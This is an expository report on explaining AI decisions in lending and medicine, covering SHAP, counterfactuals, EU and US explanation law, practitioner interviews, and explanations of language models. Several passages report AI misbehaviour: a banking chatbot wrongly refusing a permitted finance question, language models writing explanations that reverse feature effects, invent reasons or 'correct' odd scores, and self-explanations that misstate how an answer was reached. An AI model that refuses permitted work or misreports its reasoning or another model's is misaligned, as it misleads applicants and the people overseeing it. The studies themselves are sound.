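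SHAP scores are evidence only of how the model used the facts, and that evidence is incomplete. To support the rest of its justification, the lender needs accurate records, data on past repayments, and legal and moral arguments.

The limit depends on the lender's finances. If a repaid loan earns the lender $g$ and a default costs it $L$, lending at risk $p$ pays on average when $(1-p)g > pL$, which means

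$$p<\frac{g}{g+L}$$

A lender that earns £2,500 on a repaid loan and loses £7,500 on a default should refuse any applicant whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. If it earns £1,500 and loses £8,500, the limit falls to 0.15. The model doesn't include these amounts, so no explanation of the model can justify the limit.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports broad agreement that EU data protection law requires automated decisions to be justifiable. It cites two legal scholars who think a justification should let people challenge the "normative grounds" of a decision, meaning the rules and values behind it.

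### The same scores under a different limit

The limit also determines what a refused applicant should do next. The applicant's risk is 0.60, and the possible changes have these results:

| Change | New risk | If the limit is 0.25 | If the limit is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the debt | 0.10 | Loan | Loan |
| Build a longer history | 0.20 | Loan | Refusal |
| Both | 0.10 | Loan | Loan |

Under the lower limit, the lender will still refuse an applicant who waits years to build a longer history. The SHAP scores are 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for history under both limits, because SHAP explains the risk, which doesn't depend on the limit. The scores therefore don't show the applicant what to change. They also don't distinguish a refusal from an approval. Someone with high debt and a long history has a risk of 0.20 and scores of 0.10 for debt and 0 for history, whether the lender grants the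 loan under a limit of 0.25 or refuses it under a limit of 0.15.

The lender could apply SHAP to the decision instead, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. With the limit at 0.15, debt then scores 1 and history 0, which is the right advice. With the limit at 0.25, each scores 0.5, because the lender refuses only applicants with both high debt and a short history. A stricter lender might refuse anyone with either problem. Debt and history would again score 0.5 each for this applicant, but the applicant would have to change both to be approved. The same pair of scores can therefore mean "change either one" or "change both".

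### What a counterfactual explanation adds

A counterfactual explanation takes the limit into account. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the applicant's data and $t$ the limit, the usual method looks for the altered data $x'$ that solve

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le t$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered data are from the real ones. "You would have got the loan with low debt" is either true or false of the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. It also gives the applicant a chance of recourse, which means a way to get a better result next time.

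Some counterfactuals offer no recourse. Only time lengthens a credit history, and if only a lower age would have reversed a refusal, the applicant can't act on that, although it might be good grounds for a complaint. There may also be no change to the features the lender is willing to vary that would reverse the refusal. With a risk limit of 0.08, this applicant would be refused even after clearing the debt and building a longer history, because the risk would still be 0.10.

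There are often too many counterfactuals to choose from. Bordt and colleagues searched for them in a well-known German credit dataset with 20 features per person and, using a common type of complex model, found more than 100 for each individual. The formula chooses the nearest one, but someone has to define distance first. Whether paying off £5,000 is a smaller change than waiting two years depends on how the lender weighs pounds against years.

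Counterfactuals may also go out of date. Using the same data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person from one model and tested them on a different type of model that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half still worked. More may well work when a lender updates a model without changing its type, but an applicant who spends two years following the advice could still find that the new model requires something else. Like an attribution, a counterfactual also describes the model without justifying its decision, even when it is clear and possibly true, as in "You would have got the loan at a different address."

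### A right to an explanation in Europe

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. Lawyers had disagreed about this for years.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This explanation resembled a crude attribution, which lists factors with a weight for each. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient in 2019. There were also strong signs that it was untrue, because the information the customer received indicated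 very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated the customer as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Court held that people in this position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and clear enough for them to understand which of their data the system used and to contest the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company must explain even a complicated system. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court said only that it may be enough in a case like this one.

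The judgment also requires companies that plead commercial secrecy to give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

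A SHAP chart would probably not meet this standard by itself. It leaves out the limit and the rule that a short history counts only alongside high debt, both of which are part of the procedure the lender applied. It may not even show which data the model used, because debt scores zero when the comparison customers also have high debt.

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86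 can also cover decisions made by a human with a machine's help, such as a loan officer's refusal of an applicant after reading a model's score.

On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That summer, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main duties attached to them. For the kind of systems Article 86 covers, those rules and duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter, on remedies, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

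Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could reply that legislators chose to leave Article 86 unchanged, and courts will have to decide between the two arguments.

The Act's treatment of existing systems may matter more in the long run. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems that public authorities use have a later deadline. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might therefore avoid Article 86 even after 2027, but the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions. According to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided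 by the EU AI Act*, Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides for the matter.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a campaign group's interpretation, but it matches what the Court said about the purpose of the GDPR right.

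### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is narrower and more concrete. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal ones. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

SHAP fits this requirement better than the others, since a lender can sort the scores and report the top features. But the reasons depend on the reference the lender chooses, and the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of picking reasons from a scoring system. For example, a lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. Changing the reference can change the main reason from debt to history, so two lenders using the same model could, in good faith,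 send the same applicant letters with different reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 stressing that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. This guidance interprets a duty that comes from the Act and the regulation, so lenders would still have to comply with both if the bureau changed its policy.

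| Requirement | What SHAP supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the procedure and principles actually applied | Each feature's share of the risk | The limit, and how debt and history interact |
| GDPR, one possible way to comply: how different data would have changed the result | No direct answer | New runs of the model with altered data |
| AI Act: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Candidates for the main elements | Whether a person reviewed the output and could overrule it |
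| US credit law: the principal reasons | A ranking to choose reasons from | A defensible reference |

### Explanations for the regulator

Only 8.8% of the mostly academic respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey mentioned compliance as a goal, but in finance it ranks near the top. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people from banks, AI vendors, consultancies and other financial firms between April and November 2025, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed and to justify their rankings.

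The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system has to meet before anything else matters. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. One interviewee who certifies AI systems said a system without explainability would not get approval. Another said explanations were mostly for the regulator. Two interviewees from places with looser rules described automated decisions as a grey area, and one of them rarely got questions about how the models worked. This suggests that regulators create much of the demand for explanations, and that demand is weaker where regulators don't ask for them.

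One developer built a credit model from unconventional data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines, and described presenting its SHAP charts to the business side. "The business would not understand it," the developer said, because colleagues were used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights of a simpler model. The developer had to sort the features by hand, according to whether increasing them raised the score, lowered it or had a more complicated effect. The model was a commercial success and helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%. But even a clear explanation of the model would leave a refused customer wondering why app logins should count. The model also puzzled the team that built it, who had not expected having a personal loan but no credit card to count against people.

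One developer called counterfactual explanations "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A bank might prefer SHAP for that reason, even where a counterfactual would serve the applicant better.

Two interviewees at one bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. This was their understanding of their supervisors' position, and it may not reflect the actual rules. Even a mistaken belief can have the effect of a ban if it stops a bank from proposing complex models.

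Evite and colleagues found their interviewees through their own network, social media and referrals, and most interviewees worked for European institutions. The researchers did not analyse the rankings statistically, could not check what interviewees told them, and did not interview refused applicants. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that finance professionals produce explanations with regulators in mind, but it provides no evidence of whether those explanations help customers contest a decision.

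### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations cannot do this job if they come from the party whose decision is in dispute. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging or a company helping doctors to detect skin cancer, from adversarial ones, such as loans, university admissions and bail, where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft and before the Court's ruling, but their argument does not depend on how either turned out. It can be set out as follows:

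1. A lender that expects a challenge has an incentive to give explanations that the applicant cannot contest.
2. Explanations serve the purposes of the law, which include contesting a decision and doing better next time, only if they are true.
3. A complex model has no single true reason for an output. Many explanations are equally defensible.
4. The lender chooses among them, and so can pick one that suits it.
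5. An outsider who can't query the model can't check the explanation. One who can query it would do better to test the model directly.
6. Post-hoc explanations therefore fail to achieve the law's purposes in adversarial settings.

There is good evidence that many explanations are defensible. Explanation methods conflict with one another, and Bordt and colleagues found that two models can agree on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients yet produce different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agree. For tumour data, they found it hard to tell SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy from those of the same model trained on random labels. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations.

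The advice to test the model directly is also sound, particularly for discrimination, because detecting it requires comparing people. Suppose 80 applicants in each of two ethnic groups would repay a loan, and the model approves 72 of them (90%) in one group and 56 (70%) in the other. An examiner who can run the model on suitable data will find this gap, but an applicant almost certainly won't find it from an explanation of a single refusal.

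Even if a decision has no single true reason, an explanation can still be worth having. Many explanations may be defensible, but some are plainly false, such as one that blames the applicant's address when the model never used it. A counterfactual is a more definite claim about the model, and a test can refute it. Other people still need explanations even if the examiner has access to the model. Refused applicants usually can't query it, and they need some reason to suspect a fault before they ask an authority to investigate.

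The Austrian case supports both sides. As Bordt and colleagues would predict, the company's account did not reflect what its system had done, and the customer needed years of litigation to get further. Yet the account was useful because it could be checked. It implied that the customer had good credit, which contradicted the phone company's refusal of the contract, and the courts could pursue that contradiction.

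Bordt and colleagues make the strong counterargument that a lender required to tell the truth can still mislead people. From 100 valid counterfactuals, it can choose one about income and leave out one about postcode. With the limit at 0.25, our lender could truthfully advise the applicant to build a longer history and never mention that clearing the debt would work at once.

The best reply to this argument is to take the choice of explanation away from the lender. A regulator could fix the method and the reference group in advance for all cases. Better still, applicants could choose the question. Someone who asks "What if I cleared my debt?" or "What if I lived elsewhere?" gets an answer that the lender did not select, and an authority with access to the model can verify it. Direct testing would still be necessary to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. But this reply suggests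 that the argument succeeds against explanations that a lender picks in private and is much weaker when other people choose the questions.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give lenders any discretion has to forbid black-box models and favour inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. Applicants could see how a readable model treats debt and credit history without a separate explanation method. Lenders would still have some discretion, since they can often choose among several similarly accurate readable models. They would also still have to defend their rules, which applicants could now read.

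## Communication with managers, domain experts and the public

Some people who are refused a loan have a legal right to an explanation. The manager who approves the lender's model and the loan officer who sees its output all day have no such right, but they also need to understand the model.

### Who needs to know what

Job titles are a poor guide to what these people need. Suresh and colleagues point out that a category like "model consumers" groups doctors with patients, and that a scale from novice to expert ignores what people have learned from experience. They prefer to describe people by what kind of knowledge they have and what it is about. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. A loan officer may know credit files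 and local employers very well without having studied machine learning. An applicant who knows nothing about credit scoring may be the only person who knows that a missed payment was the bank's mistake.

Whatever they know already, nearly all these people want to understand the model and to know whether to trust it, but these goals are too vague to design for. The more specific objectives that Suresh and colleagues list include deciding what to do with an output, justifying an action and contesting a decision. Each objective involves smaller tasks, and one task can serve several people. An officer checks whether a prediction is reliable before following it, and an applicant might check the same thing before appealing. For the lender, the framework gives roughly this picture:

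| Audience | What they already know | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | What defaults cost and what regulators ask | Where the model is weak and whether it meets the rules |
| Business client | Its own customers and products | Whether the model suits those customers |
| Loan officer | Credit files and local borrowers | Whether this prediction is reliable enough to follow |
| Applicant | The events behind their own record | Which data counted and what would change the result |

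A SHAP chart for one applicant doesn't fully answer any of these questions. It is least useful to the manager, because a model's weaknesses become visible only across many cases.

Suresh and colleagues also consider an explanation incomplete if it leaves out the social setting. In lending, that could include redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, which still affects the data that models learn from. This is a lot to explain in a refusal letter, but a manager deciding whether the model may use postcodes needs to know it.

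### Explanations that stay with the engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) compared what organisations hoped to get from explanations with how they used them. The company Fiddler Labs led about 20 interviews with data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to debug their models and wanted help with that. They also wanted warnings when live data drifted from the training data, support for internal audits, and a way to explain predictions to customers and other business teams. One company needed explanations to answer customer complaints.

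The researchers then interviewed about 30 people from some 20 organisations about the explanations they had deployed. These mostly went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check models before launch. Of the eight deployments in the paper's table, five were for engineers, three were for experts (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators), and none were for the people affected by the decisions.

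One organisation that explained credit models for financial institutions converted Shapley values into percentages, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Customer support staff could use these figures, but customers did not see the explanations. For the applicant with high debt and a short history, the equivalent statement would be "60% of the decision was decided by your debt" (0.30 out of 0.50), which is as misleading as the scores themselves.

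Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons why organisations kept explanations in-house. Organisations used experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, but the tools' output often differed from it, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Some therefore had an expert vet each explanation before users saw it. Other organisations worried about leaking private data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and often picked out the same few unusual customers for every driver.

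Some of this caution seems reasonable, because customers, unlike engineers, usually can't investigate a strange explanation. But vetting may also hold back explanations that reveal a fault.

Organisations also lacked a way to decide why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, but that it sometimes became a formality. Bhatt and colleagues recommend that organisations first identify the audience, then ask those people what they need, and finally establish how they will use the explanation. The last step matters because a doctor who only reads an explanation needs a different tool from one who will use it to correct the model.

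Most of the organisations in the second set of interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, and about a third of the interviewees worked for non-profits. This group is probably more committed to openness than industry as a whole, yet even these organisations explained little to the public.

Practitioners who explain models to outsiders find it hard. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten described communication with non-technical people as a challenge, making it the most commonly named problem. One data scientist called the knowledge gap "the biggest gripe in the industry." Seven complained about the lack of standard approaches. Seven of the 14 named end users, who in this study include business teams and regulators, as an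 audience for explanations. Five of these seven had no standard practice for explaining models to them, and the other two had devised their own.

Habiba and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, and they spoke only to people who give explanations. Someone who receives them, such as a loan officer, might say that data scientists also know too little about lending. One interviewee, an AI safety expert, suggested telling users how well a system performs instead of how its algorithms work, which is closer to what the loan officer needs.

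Later studies report the same difficulty, including the interviews by Evite and colleagues and the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 44.1% had trouble understanding results or explaining them to end users.

### Follow-up questions

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly worked with explanations. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers studying models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and all liked getting some understanding of complex models. But 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation, 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was, and 21 wanted better explanations for subgroups, such as older women.

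"It is extremely frustrating to just look at one explanation," one interviewee said. Nearly all the interviewees raised the idea of a dialogue before the interviewers did, so leading questions don't explain its popularity. But they were giving opinions about a product that did not yet exist. They were also more familiar with the tools than most doctors or officials would be, although 11 claimed to understand the technical details of LIME and none understood those of any other method.

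A loan officer who sees scores of 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for a short history might want to ask:

- **What if the applicant cleared the debt?** The risk would fall to 0.10.
- **Does a short history count against everyone?** No. With low debt, the risk is 0.10 whatever the history.
- **Who is the applicant being compared with?** Someone with low debt and a long history.

The officer can't work out any of these answers from the scores, because the first two require new runs of the model and the third requires a record of the settings. A useful dialogue system therefore has to interpret the question, choose a calculation, run it and put the result into words. Most of the benefit comes from the extra calculations, and a simple form for changing the applicant's details would answer the first question just as well. Conversation helps people who don't know which calculation they need, but it adds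 the risk that the system will misread a question and fluently answer a different one.

Slack also helped build such a system. *TalkToModel* (2022) reports that it helped people understand predictions much better than existing tools did. The paper calls the system highly effective for healthcare workers but leaves tests in doctors' offices and other workplaces to future research.

### Whether the prose matches the scores

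Language models can easily turn attributions into paragraphs, and people generally like the result. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople's average rating for clarity rose from 1.55 for SHAP charts alone to 3.28 when text written for the context was added. Doctors' ratings rose from 3.25 to 4.2, so laypeople with the text rated clarity about as high as doctors did without it. Clinical experts in *CHiRPE* (2026) preferred charts of symptoms with a written summary to SHAP's usual charts of single words. Some of that preference may have come from grouping words into symptoms, which clinicians look for, rather than from the summary.

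Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, asked 60 people what explanations they wanted from a system that analyses patients' reviews of doctors. Most (72%) wanted text in some form, and only 8% wanted graphs alone. But 95% of respondents had a university degree and 70% claimed at least intermediate knowledge of AI, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public wants.

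None of these preferences shows that the text is true. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) checked the accuracy of such text using four datasets on lending, employment and education. From each dataset, they took 100 people who had received an unfavourable result from a model. They gave five language models each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP scores, and asked for an explanation in plain language. They then used another language model to extract the claims from the explanations, and compared those claims with the scores. They checked 100 of these extractions by hand, and 94 were fully correct.

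| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

An error in direction leads people to think that something counted against them when it counted in their favour, or the reverse. Even the best result, 98.6%, implies that between 1.4% and 4.2% of explanations with three features contain at least one such error, depending on how much the errors cluster. A lender that sent out 10,000 explanations would mislead 140 to 420 people. The two most expensive models were the most faithful, so newer and stronger models probably make fewer mistakes.

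Most of the errors sounded reasonable. Of the errors about whether a feature helped or hurt, 86% presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad result. One to five years of work experience helped every employee who had it, but gpt-4o-mini wrote that it had hurt 37 of 39. This group included more women than men, so the text correctly stated whether the most important feature had helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

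In a third of the student cases, all three top features favoured the student. The bad result was probably due to the threshold, because the researchers had assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted risk of failure above 10%. Two of the language models instead made up a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had faced difficulties in the past.

The errors may be concentrated where developers most need an accurate explanation. In *How good is my story?* (2024), researchers altered SHAP tables before giving them to language models. The models most often reversed scores that made little sense, such as one implying that past failures helped a student, which suggests that they were correcting what looked unreasonable. If a language model did this with the pneumonia data from the 1990s, doctors could read that asthma had raised a patient's predicted risk. That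 would be medically sensible, but it would misdescribe the prediction model and hide its fault.

Faithful explanations can also differ between groups. When the instructions included the applicant's race, 38% of claude-sonnet-4-6's explanations for non-white law school applicants included a disclaimer that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. These disclaimers took up part of a 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when race was included and 28.0% when it was left out.

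Software can catch some of these mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft and compares them with the SHAP table. Another component then sends corrections to the writing model. This should catch a reversed direction, but it doesn't check claims about things the table doesn't contain. For example, gpt-4o-mini explained one of its errors by writing that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which no SHAP score shows.

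A simpler measure is how much of the explanation the text includes. The medical narratives in *NEURON* (2026) covered 94% of the weight in the SHAP scores. They scored 0.793 on measures of how easily people could make sense of them, compared with 0.270 for the raw SHAP scores. But a narrative can mention every important feature and still be wrong about whether some of them raised or lowered the prediction.

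### Persuasion and better decisions

Organisations often assume that people who understand a model will follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Participants judged ten loan applications on their own and then saw advice from an AI with 70% accuracy, after which they could change their answers. One group got only the advice. Others could also use a dashboard of explanations, a conversation with preset questions, or an assistant powered by a language model. (A fifth group used a variant of the preset conversation, with similar results.)

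| | Advice only | Dashboard | Preset questions | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. To see why, let $a$ be the share of cases in which only the AI is right at first and $b$ the share in which only the person is right. If people switch in a proportion $r$ of the first kind and keep their answer in a proportion $s$ of the second, then

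$$\text{final accuracy}=\text{initial accuracy}+a\,r-b\,(1-s)$$

Compared with advice alone, the language-model assistant raised $r$ by 0.13 and lowered $s$ by 0.46. If these averages held for every case, the assistant would improve decisions only where $0.13a>0.46b$, that is, where $a$ is more than 3.5 times as large as $b$. For the preset questions, the ratio is about 1.4.

People who used the language-model assistant spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for those who got only advice. Yet the features they named as most important matched SHAP's ranking less well than those named by people who used the other interfaces. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They write in the paper's summary that conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference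 in how well people thought they understood the system. The researchers added the language-model group after registering their plan for the study, so the results for that group need to be repeated, preferably with real loan officers.

Experts might be harder to mislead. For Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased one. Chance determined who also got heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate, and the predictions changed that by the following amounts:

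| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When clinicians used the biased model, heatmaps improved their accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a useful benefit remains possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left them about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

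The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, but to spot the bias, a clinician had to notice this and realise that bone density reveals age. Telling clinicians in words that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better. The cases were also written, and clinicians who could examine the patient might have been more willing to overrule the model.

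Trials of explanations have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the more encouraging trials, in which 76 dermatologists used AI predictions with and without explanations. Their average accuracy was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them, a statistically significant gain. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average doesn't show whether explanations helped when the AI was wrong, which was the hard part of Jabbour and colleagues' test.

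*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

Clinicians can value an AI system's explanations even when it is unclear whether the system improves their accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians rated the explanations highly, especially the junior ones. Their accuracy was ten points higher with the system than without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.619). Experienced clinicians tested the system's logic against the patient data, while junior ones tended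 to build their analysis around its summary. The explanations may therefore give junior clinicians, who liked them most, the least protection against the system's errors.

Trust is a misleading target for AI explanations. Some studies in the review of clinicians' performance found that explanations lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong, which is what a good explanation should do. A hospital that judged explanations by how much trust they inspired would count this as a failure.

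Average accuracy can also hide overreliance on AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians used a language model that cited its sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when their initial answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own only 64.6% of the time. The study did not isolate the effect of the citations, but it shows why hospitals testing an explanation tool should include cases in which the AI is wrong and report those results separately.

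## Explaining large language models

Companies now use language models to answer bank customers, turn questions into database queries and summarise calls. When one of these applications goes wrong, someone has to explain the language model itself. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

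### Why scores for single words fall short

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that should answer only questions about finance. A customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses because the question seems to be about employment. SHAP or LIME could in principle score every word in the customer's question and the chatbot's instructions.

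The first obstacle is the length of the reply. Each word of it is a separate prediction, which depends on the input and on all the earlier words of the reply. With $n$ words of input and $m$ words of output, a full set of attributions contains

$$nm+\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

scores. For 500 words of input and a reply of 300 words, that makes 194,850. A developer can reduce this to one score per input word by explaining a single property of the reply, such as whether it is a refusal, but has to decide first which property matters.

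Cost is another problem. If a run of the model costs one cent, an explanation based on 1,000 altered copies of the input costs $10. Gradient methods need far fewer runs, but they require access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually lack.

The third problem is that the reason for a reply often isn't in any single word, and cheaper computing would not help with that. The scores for the chatbot's refusal would probably highlight "job applications". That may be accurate, but the developer could have guessed it. The fault is in the instructions, which don't specify how to handle a question about two subjects at once.

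A word that seems to be the obvious cause of a model's response can be irrelevant. Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The cause was in the training data, so scoring the words of the message could not have located it.

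Attribution is still usable when a language model acts as a classifier, picking a short answer from a fixed list. Most of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed worked on such tasks.

### How developers repair their applications

Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners building applications on language models, including banking chatbots and tools for summarising calls. Most preferred to fix faults by editing the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every question, because this was faster and cheaper than retraining. One had spent two months almost entirely on this. When colleagues or early users reported a case that didn't work, the team added a rule for it and someone checked whether the rule helped.

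These checks were mostly informal. One practitioner described three developers who spent an hour or two sending the system about 100 queries and reading the logs. If the results looked good, they stopped changing the prompt. Even if all 100 answers were good and the queries were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a chatbot answering 10,000 queries a day would give 300 bad answers daily.

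Teams also kept test sets, often a list of examples in a shared document. These included easy and hard questions, irrelevant ones, and attempts to get the system to produce something offensive or mention a competitor. To convince clients or managers, teams labelled the outputs by hand and calculated accuracy, but one practitioner could manage a human review only about once a month.

None of these practices involves an explanation tool. When the developers notice a fault, they mostly skip the debugging steps of locating it and finding its cause, and go straight to trying a repair. This is reasonable when a repair takes seconds to try. But a new rule can break cases that used to work, and a team that tests only a handful of examples may not notice.

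Lee and Kahng built a system to make this process more careful. The user marks a bad reply and says why it is bad. The system generates three similar questions to see whether the same fault recurs, proposes a new rule and reruns the whole test set. In tests with simulated users who followed fixed policies, 63.5% of the system's questions exposed real failures, compared with 49.7% of questions written to make the model fail and 3.1% of typical questions. In a controlled study with 16 people, the system led to more specific instructions and larger test sets than a baseline tool. The person, not the model, provides the explanations in this process by telling the system what the policy should be.

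Five interviews, all in Korean, can show that developers work this way but not how many do.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Developers and users can also ask a language model to explain its answer. The explanation may be a chain of thought (reasoning steps written before the answer) or a rationale written afterwards. Neither requires access to the model's internals, but either can be plausible without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

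An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped people to predict what the model will do next. Researchers test this by showing people a question and the model's answer, then asking them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. They do this with and without the explanation, and measure its usefulness as

$$\Delta=\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

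The name for this is counterfactual simulatability. Unlike a rating of plausibility, it penalises a convincing explanation that misleads people.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth ran the test with 28 volunteers. They used 50 yes-or-no questions, each with seven changed versions, and explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?"

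| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "some" and similar words changed | 82% | 84% |
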